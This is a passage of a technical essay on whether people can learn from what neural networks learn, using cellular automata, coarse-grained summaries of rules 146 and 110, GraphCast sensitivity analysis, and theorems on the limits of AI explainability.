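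The level at which a model simulates also matters. A climate model computes successive states of something coarser than molecules. A network could learn an approximate update rule for such coarse states and apply it repeatedly. Its weights would then hold one abstraction, the choice of coarse states and the rule for updating them, but each forecast would still require a simulation.

### When the rule itself is the discovery

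Epiplexity measures a program's length, regardless of whether the reader already knows the program. Rule 30's table takes only eight bits, but for someone who has seen only the rows, those bits fully explain how the rows arise. A short force law would do the same for a set of orbits. A short program can therefore be the best possible result of a microscope AI project.

The formal definition can allow for prior knowledge, because the program can receive any fixed text, including a description of the rule, without that text counting towards the measure. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner has the simulator's source code. Without the code, the learner has to discover a description of the simulator from its output. Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics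 of Systems and Observers*, reach a related result with a measure that has no time limit. They prove that whether behaviour counts as emergent depends on the formal theory an observer starts with, but not on the observer's programming language or method of measurement.

The collapse occurs only if the learner has enough computation to use the code. In the invented example, an observer with 2,000 operations per row couldn't run the update rule for 64 steps even if given it. For that observer, the catalogue would remain the best program, and most of its 6,000 bits would still be new information. Similarly, people who already knew the rule of Life still had to discover gliders. A catalogue of what a rule produces can therefore be new even to the person who invented the rule, who would learn nothing from being told the rule itself.

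In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tested whether a network can learn part of a rule that its training never shows directly. The rule was cellular automaton rule 150, which makes a cell 1 if an odd number of the three cells above it are 1s. Gray chose one of the eight possible patterns of three cells and didn't train the network on its predictions wherever that pattern occurred. The network could learn the hidden pattern's value only indirectly, because a wrong value would cause errors at later steps, which training did correct.

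Guessing from similar cases fails here. If the hidden pattern is 101, which gives 0, the three patterns that differ from it in one cell (001, 111 and 100) all give 1. A two-layer transformer still found the right value in 8 of 80 short training runs, and in 47 of 60 with longer training on patterns that had failed at first. Gray fitted a formula to the function computed by two networks that got every hidden case right, and recovered the odd-or-even rule.

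This is good evidence that a network can learn an unobserved part of a rule and that people can extract it. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because there are only eight patterns, and anyone could feed each one to the network and record the outputs without looking inside. Gray also showed that an ordinary equation solver can find the missing entry from two steps of data. Reading the internals would be more valuable in a domain where nobody knows which quantities the rule acts on, because there would be no list of patterns to try.

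*Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) tests two-layer transformers that, like Burtsev's network, must infer unfamiliar rules from the first few rows. A method for discovering rules could be more useful to a person than any rule it finds.

### The work that remains after finding a rule

Someone who discovers a rule may still have to do all the computation needed to forecast its results. Bennett's logical depth measures that computation, roughly, by the running time of a string's shortest program. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2017) define it to allow programs a few bits longer than the shortest, so a slightly longer but much faster program can count.

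Epiplexity is a program's length under a limit on its running time, while depth is a running time under a limit on the program's length. A distant row of rule 30 shows the difference most clearly. The row looks random to an observer with little computation, and an observer with enough computation can generate it from a tiny program, so its epiplexity is low for both. Its depth is probably high, although nobody has proved this.

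*What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) states the slow growth law, under which a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones. Bennett (1994) compares this to a bottle of sterile nutrient, which does not suddenly turn into bacteria even though life did develop over geological time. An automaton that starts from a simple row therefore cannot produce a deep row in a few steps, whatever its rule. If a model forecasts only a few steps ahead, a person who extracts the rule can make the same forecasts with little work. For forecasts a million steps ahead, the same rule may be almost useless without a computer.

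### Transfer to other tasks

Training on automata can make a network better at unrelated tasks. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained separate copies of the language model GPT-2, each on a single elementary rule. They then froze the copies, trained only new input and output layers, and tested them on puzzles with changing coloured shapes and on predicting moves in chess games. Copies trained on class IV rules did best overall. Those trained on class I and II rules learned the puzzles more slowly, and some trained on class III rules also did poorly.

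Every elementary rule has an eight-bit table, so a model that had learned only its table should have gained about as much from one rule as from another. Zhang and colleagues found a hint that many models had learned something else. The next row depends only on the current one, but in models trained on more complex rules, the attention layers gave more weight to the ten most recent rows. They conclude that these models learned more complicated solutions than the table. That is plausible, but high attention to earlier rows doesn't show that those rows changed the prediction. Activation patching could test whether they did.

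Their explanation for the poor class III results, that such rules are too random to learn from, doesn't fit all the cases. Two of the three rules they name, 150 and 105, have exact algebraic shortcuts. (Rule 105 is rule 150 with every output reversed.) Both have plenty of structure, but it depends on whether a count is odd or even, which networks often fail to learn.

Finzi and colleagues saw a similar effect of structure on transfer in chess. They trained some models on games with the moves written before the final board, and others on the same games with the final board first. Putting the board first makes the task harder, because the model has to work out how the game reached that position, and it gave higher epiplexity. After further training, both kinds of model solved chess puzzles equally well, but the models trained with the board first were better at judging which side was ahead.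 They caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learned is relevant to a given new task.

The effect also extends to ordinary language models. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models first on 164 million tokens from automata whose update rules were small random neural networks, and then on normal text. For models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters, this gave 4% to 6% lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, than training on text alone. Starting with the automaton data even worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Every sequence had its own rule, so the models had to infer each rule from what they had just read. This is probably closer to the skill that helps with text than knowledge of any one automaton would be.

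Microscope AI needs insights that people can use, but in each of these experiments the network that learned from the automata also did the new task. A person who memorized the table of a class IV rule would not get better at chess. For people to learn from these results, researchers would have to examine the network and describe what it reuses. Lee and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which narrows the search. But a description of those layers might mainly teach people how transformers keep track of context, and little about the automata.

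## Coarse descriptions of irreducible processes

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, argue that irreducibility is a problem for physics only if physicists need infinitely precise predictions, and they usually need only coarse ones. An automaton that nobody can predict cell by cell may still have coarse properties that are easy to predict, just as a gas has a predictable pressure.

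### A summary with a rule of its own

To look for such summaries, Israeli and Goldenfeld divide an automaton's row into blocks of N cells and replace each block with one symbol. They then look for a rule that predicts the next row of symbols from the current one. If A is the original rule, P is the replacement of blocks by symbols, and B is the rule for the symbols, their condition is

P(Aᴺ(x)) = B(P(x)) for every starting row x

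where Aᴺ means N steps of A. On the left, we run the automaton for N steps and then summarise the result. On the right, we summarise the starting row and then take one step with B. If the two always agree, anyone who wants only the summary can discard the cells at the start and run B from then on. The condition mentions only one step of B, but it covers all later steps too, because each of them starts from a correct summary.

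One step of B corresponds to N steps of A because influence travels at most one cell per step. After N steps, a block therefore depends only on its own starting cells and those of the two blocks beside it. We can check a proposed summary by running every possible starting pattern of three neighbouring blocks for N steps. The summary fails if two patterns with the same three symbols lead to different symbols for the middle block. A summary that gives every block the same symbol always passes, so Israeli and Goldenfeld exclude it.

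### Rule 146 in blocks of three

Their main example is rule 146, a class III rule whose output looks like noise:

| Left, own and right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the cell | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells in threes and replace each group with a single cell, which is 1 if the group is 111 and 0 otherwise. The new cells follow rule 128, which makes a cell 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step.

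If the starting blocks are 111 111 110, one step of rule 146 determines seven cells, 1111110. The second step determines five, 11110, and the third determines only the middle block, 110, which counts as 0. If we summarise first, the three blocks become 1, 1 and 0, and applying rule 128 to them also gives 0.

There are 512 such starting patterns, but we don't need to check them all. Rule 146 produces a 1 only from 111, 100 and 001, so three 1s in a row must come from three overlapping patterns on this list. After 100, the next pattern has to start with 00, so it can only be 001. After 001, the next has to start with 01, and nothing on the list does. So all three patterns must be 111, which means three 1s in a row can come only from five. By the same reasoning, those five must come from seven, and the seven from nine. The middle block is therefore 111 after three steps only if all three blocks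 started as 111, which is rule 128.

Rule 128 has a shortcut. A block counts as 1 after k steps of rule 128 only if it and the k blocks on either side all started as 1. To forecast a block 300 steps of rule 146 ahead, we only need to check whether 201 blocks contain nothing but 1s. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for the individual cells, though rule 146 has not been proved irreducible.

However, the summary leaves out nearly everything. In a random starting row, one block in eight is 111. After three steps the proportion is one in 512, and after six it is one in 32,768. From then on, someone who always guessed 0 for a block's value in the summary would almost never be wrong, even though the cells would still look like noise. So the summary describes how solid runs of 1s quickly die out, but not the pattern that remains.

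### What counts as a success

Israeli and Goldenfeld found summaries for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including rules in all four of Wolfram's classes. They found none for the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the rules obtained from them by swapping left and right, 0 and 1, or both. Rules 30, 45 and 106 are in class III, but rule 154 is in class II, whose members settle into simple patterns, so failing to find a summary is not a sign that a process is irreducible.

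A successful coarse description also doesn't show that a process is predictable in any useful sense. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule proved to be universal, so it is the most important test of the objection. Its cells can never form the pattern 01010 after the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of five and wrote 1 for 01010 and 0 for every other block. The summary therefore becomes all 0s after one step and stays that way, which is rule 0. This is a correct prediction about an irreducible process, but the prediction is only that one pattern never comes back, and Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial. Sornette and Osorio (2010), in *Prediction*, go too far when they cite it as evidence that rule 110 becomes fairly simple and predictable at the right scale.

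The same trick works for most elementary rules. A note by Wolfram, *Surjectivity and injectivity*, states that under exactly 30 of them every pattern that can appear in the starting row can also appear later. Under each of the other 226, some pattern can never reappear, so a summary that marks only that pattern will follow rule 0. Fukś and Skelton (2012), in *Classification of two-dimensional binary cellular automata with respect to surjectivity*, list the 30 exceptions by type, and all 16 failures are among them. The full count then looks like this:

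| Elementary rules | Number | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Some pattern can never reappear | 226 | At least the trivial one |
| Every pattern can reappear, and the rule only copies, reverses or exclusive-ors cells | 14 | Algebraic, as for rule 90 |
| Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror versions | 16 | None known |

So trivial summaries and rules that people could already predict can account for all 240 successes. Some of the 226 rules, such as rule 146, also have better summaries, but we can't tell from the total how many do.

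A few of the other summaries are more informative. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic, in which each 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* summarises pairs of cells by the number of cars in them, and the three resulting symbols follow their own rule. They show empty road, flowing traffic and jams, which a traffic planner would want to know about.

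Another example is Albert and Culik's universal automaton, which has 14 states. They left part of its rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by leaving the cell unchanged. Each pair of cells can then be summarized by one of four symbols, which never changes. The summary records three types of lasting structure and ignores the complicated activity around them. This is better than the result for rule 110 because the structures are real, but the only prediction is that they will stay where they are.

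Israeli and Goldenfeld also construct an irreducible process with a less trivial summary. Each cell has a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128, and the summary keeps only the digits. This proves that such summaries can exist, but the letters and digits never affect each other, so the example amounts to two separate automata in one row. A gas is a more interesting example because its pressure results from the same molecules whose paths nobody can predict.

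### Larger blocks and approximate summaries

With two symbols, the number of possible summaries grows from 254 for blocks of three to 65,534 for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Israeli and Goldenfeld could search all two-symbol summaries only for blocks of up to four. They suspected that more computing power would resolve the 16 failures.

Their reason is that the rules for large blocks contain very little information for their size. A table that advances blocks of four cells by four steps has 4,096 entries of four bits each, but the original eight-bit rule determines them all, so the table has many regularities that a summary might use. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules had a two-symbol summary, compared with about one in 16 million random automata with four symbols. In experiments on random rule tables, the success rate approached 100%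 as the tables became simpler.

Some of this evidence doesn't carry over to rule 30. One experiment counted automata with patterns that can never reappear, and rule 30 has none at any block size. Another excluded such trivial summaries by requiring the two symbols to cover equally many patterns, and success still became nearly certain for the simplest tables. But those tables were generated at random, so it is still a guess that rule 30 will have a summary at some larger scale.

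Later searches have not found a summary for any of the 16 failures. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, report that the ratio of rules with summaries to rules without them rises strongly as the blocks get larger. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, looked for every case where one elementary rule summarises another, using blocks of up to seven cells. Their program assigns symbols to block patterns one at a time and backtracks at the first contradiction, which for blocks of four took about 200 times fewer comparisons than testing complete summaries one by one. They found 56 new pairs of rules, all with blocks of five or six, and in many of them the summary is rule 0 or its opposite, rule 255. None of the pairs involves the 16 failures. Song and Grochow leave open whether those rules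 have summaries, since no known method could prove that a rule has none at any block size.

Exactness may also be the wrong criterion. *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, by Weeks, Polack and Stepney, compares two summaries of rule 186 that group cells in blocks of two. The exact one follows rule 128 and describes only triangles that soon disappear. The other follows rule 170 and is sometimes wrong, but it describes the diagonal stripes that last. The paper suggests judging summaries by mutual information, which measures how much a summary tells us about the cells. By that measure, a summary that is sometimes wrong can be better than an exact one that describes very little.

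Physics mostly uses approximate summaries. *Cellular Automata* (2026) describes the usual procedure: average over blocks and check whether the averages roughly follow a simpler rule, possibly one with some randomness. For moving particles or cars, this often gives an equation for how density changes, and researchers have to measure how flow depends on density from the automaton. Israeli and Goldenfeld did not look for approximate summaries, so their 16 failures do not show that rule 30 lacks a useful one.

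### Whether a simulator contains its summaries

Suppose a network simulates rule 146 exactly and stores each cell's value in its activations. If a researcher trains a probe that detects 111 blocks perfectly, this does not show that the network has learned the summary, because the probe can add up a block's three cell values and check whether the total is 3. Similarly, a probe could read the density of traffic from a network that tracks every car, or the temperature of a gas from one that tracks every molecule's energy. Every summary is a function of the state, so in principle anyone with the full state can compute it.

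Three controls can help show whether the network, rather than the probe, computes any of the summary. The first compares the probe's results with those from the raw input and an untrained network, as Gomezjurado Gonzalez did for the Collatz networks. The second trains probes for arbitrary summaries of the same form, such as one that marks only 010 blocks. If the network treats 111 as special, 111 should be easier to read than 010. The third removes the parts of the activations that encode single cells. A probe should then be able to read the summary only if the network stores it separately, because the probe can no longer calculate it from the cells.

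A summary can pass all three tests without affecting the network's predictions. To check for an effect, we need to edit the summary and leave the cells unchanged. In the example 111 111 110, the third block counts as 0, so the middle block should count as 0 three steps later. A researcher could change the third block's summary to 1 inside the network while its cells are still 110. The network's forecast for the middle block should then change to 1 if it forecasts 111 blocks by applying rule 128 to stored summaries, and stay at 0 if it works from the cells.

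This edit can easily go wrong. If the probe just adds up three cell values, pushing the activations in the probe's direction will also change those cells, so the forecast may change even though the network has no stored summary. Researchers therefore have to check that the cells can still be read as 110 after the edit. The edit can also miss a stored summary, because the forecast might not change if the network has a second copy.

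What we should expect to find in a network depends partly on what it has to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish details that stop mattering from those that continue to matter. With blocks of six, rule 146 has pairs of patterns that lead to the same future, so merging them loses nothing in the long run. Even a network that has to predict every cell could save a little computation by merging them. But the summary that follows rule 128 merges blocks such as 000 and 010, and the difference between such blocks can spread through the cells without limit. No network could predict the exact row from that summary alone. The summary would be useful only if the network had to predict nothing but 111 blocks, or if it lacked the computation to simulate and could be only partly accurate.

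A summary that a probe can read but the network doesn't use is worth little for microscope AI, because the researcher already had the idea for the summary and could have tested it just as well on the network's outputs.

Extracting the update rule can be more useful, because people can sometimes derive a summary from the rule by reasoning. *Software in the natural world* (2024) generalises Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition to other processes under the name computational closure. Where it holds, coarse-graining the theory of the level below gives the theory of the coarse level. Someone who found the eight-entry table of rule 146 in a network's weights could discover the link to rule 128 by trying at most 254 summaries. With blocks of seven, there would be far too many to try. If a network already used a good summary, reading it out would save people that search.

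### Do good summaries belong to the world or to the observer?

If different learners tend to find the same summaries, people have a better chance of understanding what a network has learned. This is the hope behind the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. It starts from the observation that most details of a system have no predictable effect on anything far away. For example, collisions in a gas quickly scramble information about any one molecule, so somebody across the room, or an hour later, can find out only a few totals, such as the energy and the number of molecules. Wentworth argues that these totals are the natural summary of the gas, and that people, other animals and neural networks will mostly arrive at them because nothing else is useful at a distance.

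Wentworth and David Lorell later gave this idea a mathematical form, which they call a natural latent. In 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, for example, the first 500 rolls don't help us predict the last 500 once we know how the die is loaded. We can also estimate the loading from either half. They prove that when a quantity meets both conditions, any other variable that makes the parts independent must contain the same information, at least approximately. A learner that explains the rolls with some hidden variable therefore has to represent the loading, however the learner was built.

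The hypothesis does not imply that every process has a summary. Fukś and Skelton describe a balance theorem: if a rule can produce every pattern, then all patterns of the same length have equally many predecessors. So if coin flips set the starting row of rule 30, every later row is also statistically a series of coin flips. One part of that row gives no information about any other part, and a learner has no shared quantity like the loading of the die to find. The same is true of all 16 failures. This doesn't rule out an exact summary, because it is also true of rule 90, which has one.

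On the alternative view, a good summary depends on the observer's limits, as epiplexity depends on the observer's computing budget. Observers may also want different amounts of detail. For Rule 146, the two-symbol summary keeps almost nothing, while a 62-symbol summary of blocks of six cells keeps almost everything. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that both the system and the observer matter, because the system determines which summaries have rules of their own and the observer chooses among them.

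This compromise seems right for exact summaries, but it leaves open whether networks will make the same choice as people. The natural abstraction hypothesis is most convincing when observers cannot see the whole state. A forecaster cannot simulate molecules whose positions nobody has measured, however much computation it has, so even a very powerful network would need something like temperature. But a network that can see an automaton's whole starting row has reason to summarise only if it is short of computation or is asked a coarse question.

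To vary these two limits separately, researchers could train networks with different architectures and computing budgets on one automaton, hide part of the starting row from some of them, and use edits like the one above to find which summaries each network relies on. If Wentworth is right, networks that see only part of the row should rely on the same summaries even when they have plenty of computation. If the summaries change with the budget, or differ between architectures with the same budget, they depend more on the observer than the hypothesis allows.

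The existing evidence doesn't settle this. In Finzi and colleagues' experiment with rule 54, the models seem to have replaced a catalogue of patterns with the rule itself once they had enough computation. But they saw the whole starting row, so this result is compatible with Wentworth's view, and nobody checked which summaries they used. Several language models trained on Othello represent the same board, but the board is the full state of the game, not a summary of it.

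If people and networks find the same summaries, microscope AI would be less useful in familiar domains, because people could understand what they read in a network but would often know it already. New summaries would then most likely come from data that people have not been able to study closely, for example because there is too much of it or its patterns involve too many variables at once.

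## Explaining a single prediction

Suppose a network correctly predicts that a certain cell of an automaton will be 0. If the network simulated the automaton, the update rule and the loop in its weights alone don't explain why this cell is 0, because the network uses them for every prediction. An explanation also has to mention the starting row, and there are several ways to do that, which take very different amounts of work.

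### Four answers for one cell

Under rule 30, a cell's next value is its left neighbour's current value, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. Suppose seven cells start as 0110100, and a network predicts that the middle one will be 0 after three steps. Only these seven cells can affect the middle cell's value at that step.

One way to explain the prediction is to give the full trajectory. The seven cells determine the middle five at the next step, which are 10011. Those determine the middle three, 111, which in turn give 0. Anyone can check these nine updates, but they explain only this row, and a prediction 1,000 steps ahead would take a million updates.

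A shorter answer is the part of the starting row that settled the outcome. Here, as long as the first, second, fourth and fifth cells are 0, 1, 0 and 1, the middle cell will be 0 after three steps, whatever the other three cells are. We can't drop any of the four. This answer covers eight starting rows instead of one, but we have to find it first. The obvious way to check it is to run all eight rows, and the number of runs doubles with every cell left open. After 20 steps a cell depends on 41 starting cells, so checking an answer that specifies 21 of them this way would take about a million runs.

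People who ask why something happened often want to know what would have changed the outcome. Reversing the first, second or fifth cell changes the outcome to 1. Reversing the fourth does not, although it was one of the four cells that settled the outcome. Reversing the sixth alone does not either, but reversing the fourth and sixth together does. A list of cells that would each change a prediction if reversed alone may therefore omit some that helped determine it.

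Finding the smallest change usually takes a search, but rule 30 doesn't need one. The leftmost starting cell that can affect the outcome does so only through the left neighbour at each step, and reversing a left neighbour always reverses the new cell. We can therefore change a cell's value after 1,000 steps by reversing the starting cell 1,000 places to its left, without running any steps or knowing the value we are changing. This insight is transferable but odd, because it lets a person change the outcome without helping them predict it.

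The last kind of answer is a coarse summary. Nobody has found a useful one for rule 30, but rule 146 has one. To explain why a block of three cells is not 111 after 300 steps, it is enough to point to one of the 201 surrounding blocks that was not 111 at the start. That answer is complete, requires no simulation and works the same way for every starting row. But it explains a much coarser fact than the value of a cell.

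| Answer | For the cell under rule 30 | Work for t steps | What a person can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | 0110100, 10011, 111, 0 | t² updates | Check this prediction |
| Part that settled the outcome | First, second, fourth and fifth cells | Number of runs doubles with each open cell | Predict other rows with the same values there |
| Smallest change | Reverse the first cell | None under rule 30, often a long search | Change the outcome |
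| Coarse summary | None known | Little, once someone has the summary | Predict a coarser fact |

### When only the steps explain the outcome

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's small-scale rules and conditions, but only by simulation. The full trajectory is then the only explanation of that state. One example is the R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life that grows and throws off gliders for 1,103 steps before it settles down. The only known way to find out from the five cells that the pattern will settle, or when, is to run it.

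In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008), Bedau describes weakly emergent outcomes as having an explanation that nobody can compress. The explanation goes through all the small-scale causes in order, and leaving some out would break it. This differs from older, more mysterious ideas of emergence, in which the whole has powers that its parts could never account for.

The word "only" is hard to justify, because it is very hard to prove that a process has no shortcut. Tabatabaei Ghomi's criticism of this family of theories, that irreducibility leaves room for approximate predictions, also applies here. In Rule 30, the value of a cell after 1,000 steps may be weakly emergent, but the fact that reversing one distant cell would change it is not, because that can be proved from the rule in two sentences. So it seems better to describe facts as weakly emergent than processes, and whether a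 prediction has a short explanation depends on exactly what we ask about it.

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), the philosopher Claus Beisbart argues that reproducing a phenomenon is not enough to explain it. Beisbart rejects Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's 1996 suggestion that people might one day hear "Can you explain it?" as "Can you grow it?", because explaining would then no longer differ from describing. A simulation does contain an explanation if its derivation contains laws, causes or mechanisms, or unifies many phenomena. For example, a weather simulation built on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the motion of fluids, derives the weather from laws. By that standard, a full trajectory of nine correct updates under rule 30 qualifies fairly well as an explanation, since it applies a stated rule to stated facts. But it includes the third, sixth and seventh cells,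 and Beisbart requires an explanation to leave out irrelevant details like these.

Beisbart mainly asks when a person who gets a prediction from a deep network understands why the predicted event happens. Beisbart summarises several philosophers' accounts in five conditions. There has to be an explanation, and it has to be at least roughly correct. The person has to accept it, have good reasons to accept it, and be able to reason with it, for example by working out what would have happened if the facts had been slightly different.

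Someone who has trained a network and used it for one prediction, without studying its internals, normally fails these conditions. They can argue only that the input data are correct and that the network's function maps such inputs to correct outputs, so the prediction is correct. The claim about the function may break down into laws or causes, but they can't tell whether it does. A good track record supports the claim but doesn't reveal any laws or causes behind it, and a network with a narrow range of uses may succeed by picking up correlations. Beisbart is also wary of the best-known success, in which Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on planetary orbits. They had already built Newton's second and third laws into the network, so Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

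Interpretability could supply most of what is missing for a network that simulates rule 30. Someone who found the eight-entry table in the weights and checked that the network uses it would have a correct explanation and good reasons to accept it. They would still have trouble reasoning with it. They could say what happens if the leftmost cell changes, but for most other changes they would have to run the rule again. Beisbart considers letting them use the network to work out these changes, and replies that the understanding would then belong to the person and the machine together. A copy of the model doesn't count as a transferable insight for a similar reason.

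Comparing several runs can explain more than a single run can. Beisbart discusses a study in which Knüsel and Baumberger ran a machine-learning model of the Earth's temperature with and without the warming effect of human activity. Only the run that included this effect reproduced the observed warming, which suggests that human activity is at least part of the cause. The inference requires that changing one input leaves the other causes unchanged, and researchers often can't be sure of this when their data covers only a few variables. The comparison also identifies only one cause and doesn't show the mechanism. In an automaton, the experimenter sets every cell, so they can change one and know that the others start the same.

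### Working backwards through a weather model

Asking what would have changed the outcome is more practical with weather models, because their inputs are quantities such as temperature and wind, which can change by small amounts. Nobody has to search through combinations of reversed cells. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train a network, calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error. It can also calculate the effect of a small change in each input, and one pass backwards through the model does this for millions of inputs at once.

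*Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave From Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* (Vonich and Hakim, 2024) applied this to GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. GraphCast moves the weather forward six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 passes. Vonich and Hakim made a forecast from the recorded weather before the heatwave and compared it with what happened. They used the gradient of the error to adjust the starting conditions slightly, forecast again, and repeated this many times. The adjusted start reduced the ten-day error over the region by more than 90%. With longer forecasts, they found improvements out to about 23 days.

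Meteorologists had long made similar calculations with adjoint models, which trace small changes backwards through a conventional weather model. Adjoint models treat the effect of a change as proportional to its size, an assumption that holds only for short forecasts. Recalculating the gradient after every adjustment avoids much of that problem.

An adjustment found this way could explain the forecast error by showing where the starting conditions were slightly wrong. But with millions of inputs to adjust and the correct outcome known in advance, the procedure may instead find changes that merely cancel out GraphCast's own mistakes. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather. Its forecast of the heatwave improved by a similar amount, which is good evidence that the adjustments reflect something about the atmosphere and not just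 GraphCast's mistakes.

In their second study, *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of two forecasts a day throughout 2020. GraphCast's ten-day error fell by 86% on average, and its forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days, about twice the traditional limit of two weeks. But the same adjustments reduced Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21%, at around four days. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments correct both errors in the starting data and biases in GraphCast. The large difference between the models doesn't seem to give meteorologists a simple way to tell which part of any one adjustment corrects the data and which part corrects for GraphCast's biases.

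Each adjustment belongs to one forecast, and the next day's weather needs a new one. But the average adjustment over the year mostly strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Researchers can use this, for instance to check whether the standard starting data make the circulation too weak. So explanations that each apply to only one case can together reveal something general, if researchers collect enough of them and the cases have something in common. There is less reason to expect this for cells of rule 30, since we already know one change that always works and have learned nothing about the values from it.

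### What the theorems rule out

Some researchers have tried to prove that explanations of complex models must fail. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Rao proves that any explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input, a result called the Complexity Gap Theorem. Otherwise, the explanation's short program would also compute the model, and the model would be just as simple as the explanation.

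"At least one input" may mean very few inputs. Suppose a network applies rule 30 correctly to every row of 64 cells except one, for which it has memorised a wrong answer. An exact description of the network has to include that row and that answer. "It applies rule 30" is shorter but fails on one row in about 18 quintillion. Rao distinguishes an explanation's average error from its worst error. Here the average error is practically zero, but the worst error is as large as possible.

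Which of the two explanations is better depends on what it is for. Someone who wants to learn about the automaton should prefer the shorter one, because the exception is a fact about the network, not about rule 30. The same is true of LifeGPT's mistakes on nearly empty boards. But an auditor who suspects that somebody has planted a hidden trigger needs to know about the exception. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out more generally that no explanation of a network is best until we specify how precise it should be and how to measure precision.

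An explanation of a single prediction needs to hold only for inputs close to the actual one. Rao notes that such an explanation can be very simple. If a model's output never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the input, then an explanation that just repeats the prediction is accurate to within δ for every input less than δ/L away. But in a chaotic process, L grows quickly with the length of the forecast. For the map 4x(1 − x), the range over which the explanation holds halves with each step. The problem is worse for Rule 30, where changing a single cell can reverse the outcome for any starting row.

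Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the environment is complex, the model performs well in it, people can interpret the explanation of the model, and that explanation is completely faithful to the model. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program could calculate the model's output probabilities from it, to any precision. They assume only that an interpretable explanation must be short, and don't otherwise define interpretability.

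Their inequality rests on the idea behind the two-part code. Take an input X and the right output Y. Someone who has a faithful explanation of how the model treats X can recover the model's probabilities. They then need only log₂ 1/Q(Y | X) more bits to pick out the right output, where Q is the probability that the model gives it. The explanation and these extra bits together describe Y, so they can't be shorter than the shortest possible description of Y given X. Apart from a logarithmic term and a constant, this gives

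average of log₂ 1/Q(Y | X) + average length of the explanation ≥ average of C(Y | X)

where C(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X. If the right outputs take 1,000 bits to produce and the model leaves only 200 bits to specify, a faithful explanation needs roughly 800 bits.

The inequality is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the paper draws. A program can produce Y by simply printing it, so C(Y | X) can never be much larger than the output itself. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation to be much longer than the model's answer. For a large image, that could be far more than anyone would read, but for a paragraph of text the bound is about a paragraph, and for a row of 64 cells it is at most about 64 bits. A faithful explanation of a large language model may well have to be enormous, but this inequality doesn't prove that.

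Both results reveal little about simulators, because Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on how long a program may run. A short program can compute any row of rule 30 from the starting row, so C(Y | X) is small and the four aims no longer conflict. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this case but think it unlikely for tasks such as writing text. They leave limits on running time to future work. If a network simulates the automaton exactly, the rule and a loop are a short, perfectly faithful explanation, but these theorems do not measure the work it takes to use it.

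The two papers warn regulators against demanding explanations that are both simple and perfectly faithful. Scientists rarely demand this. The rule for predicting a glider, for example, has exceptions but is still one of the most useful things to know about the Game of Life.

### Measuring an explanation against brute force

If explanations are usually imperfect, it would help to measure how much a given one achieves. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose using the explanation to prove how accurate a network is. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a list. Running such a network on every possible list proves its accuracy, but this takes about 16.8 million runs for lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same thing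 with less computation. For example, if they can show that the network attends more strongly to the larger number in each of the 4,096 pairs, they no longer have to treat every list separately.

The study compared 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starts. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding led to better guarantees for a given length. However, the shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy than the network really had. The main obstacle was noise. A trained network deviates from the tidy mechanism in many small ways, with no pattern that a proof could use, so the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the deviations add up.

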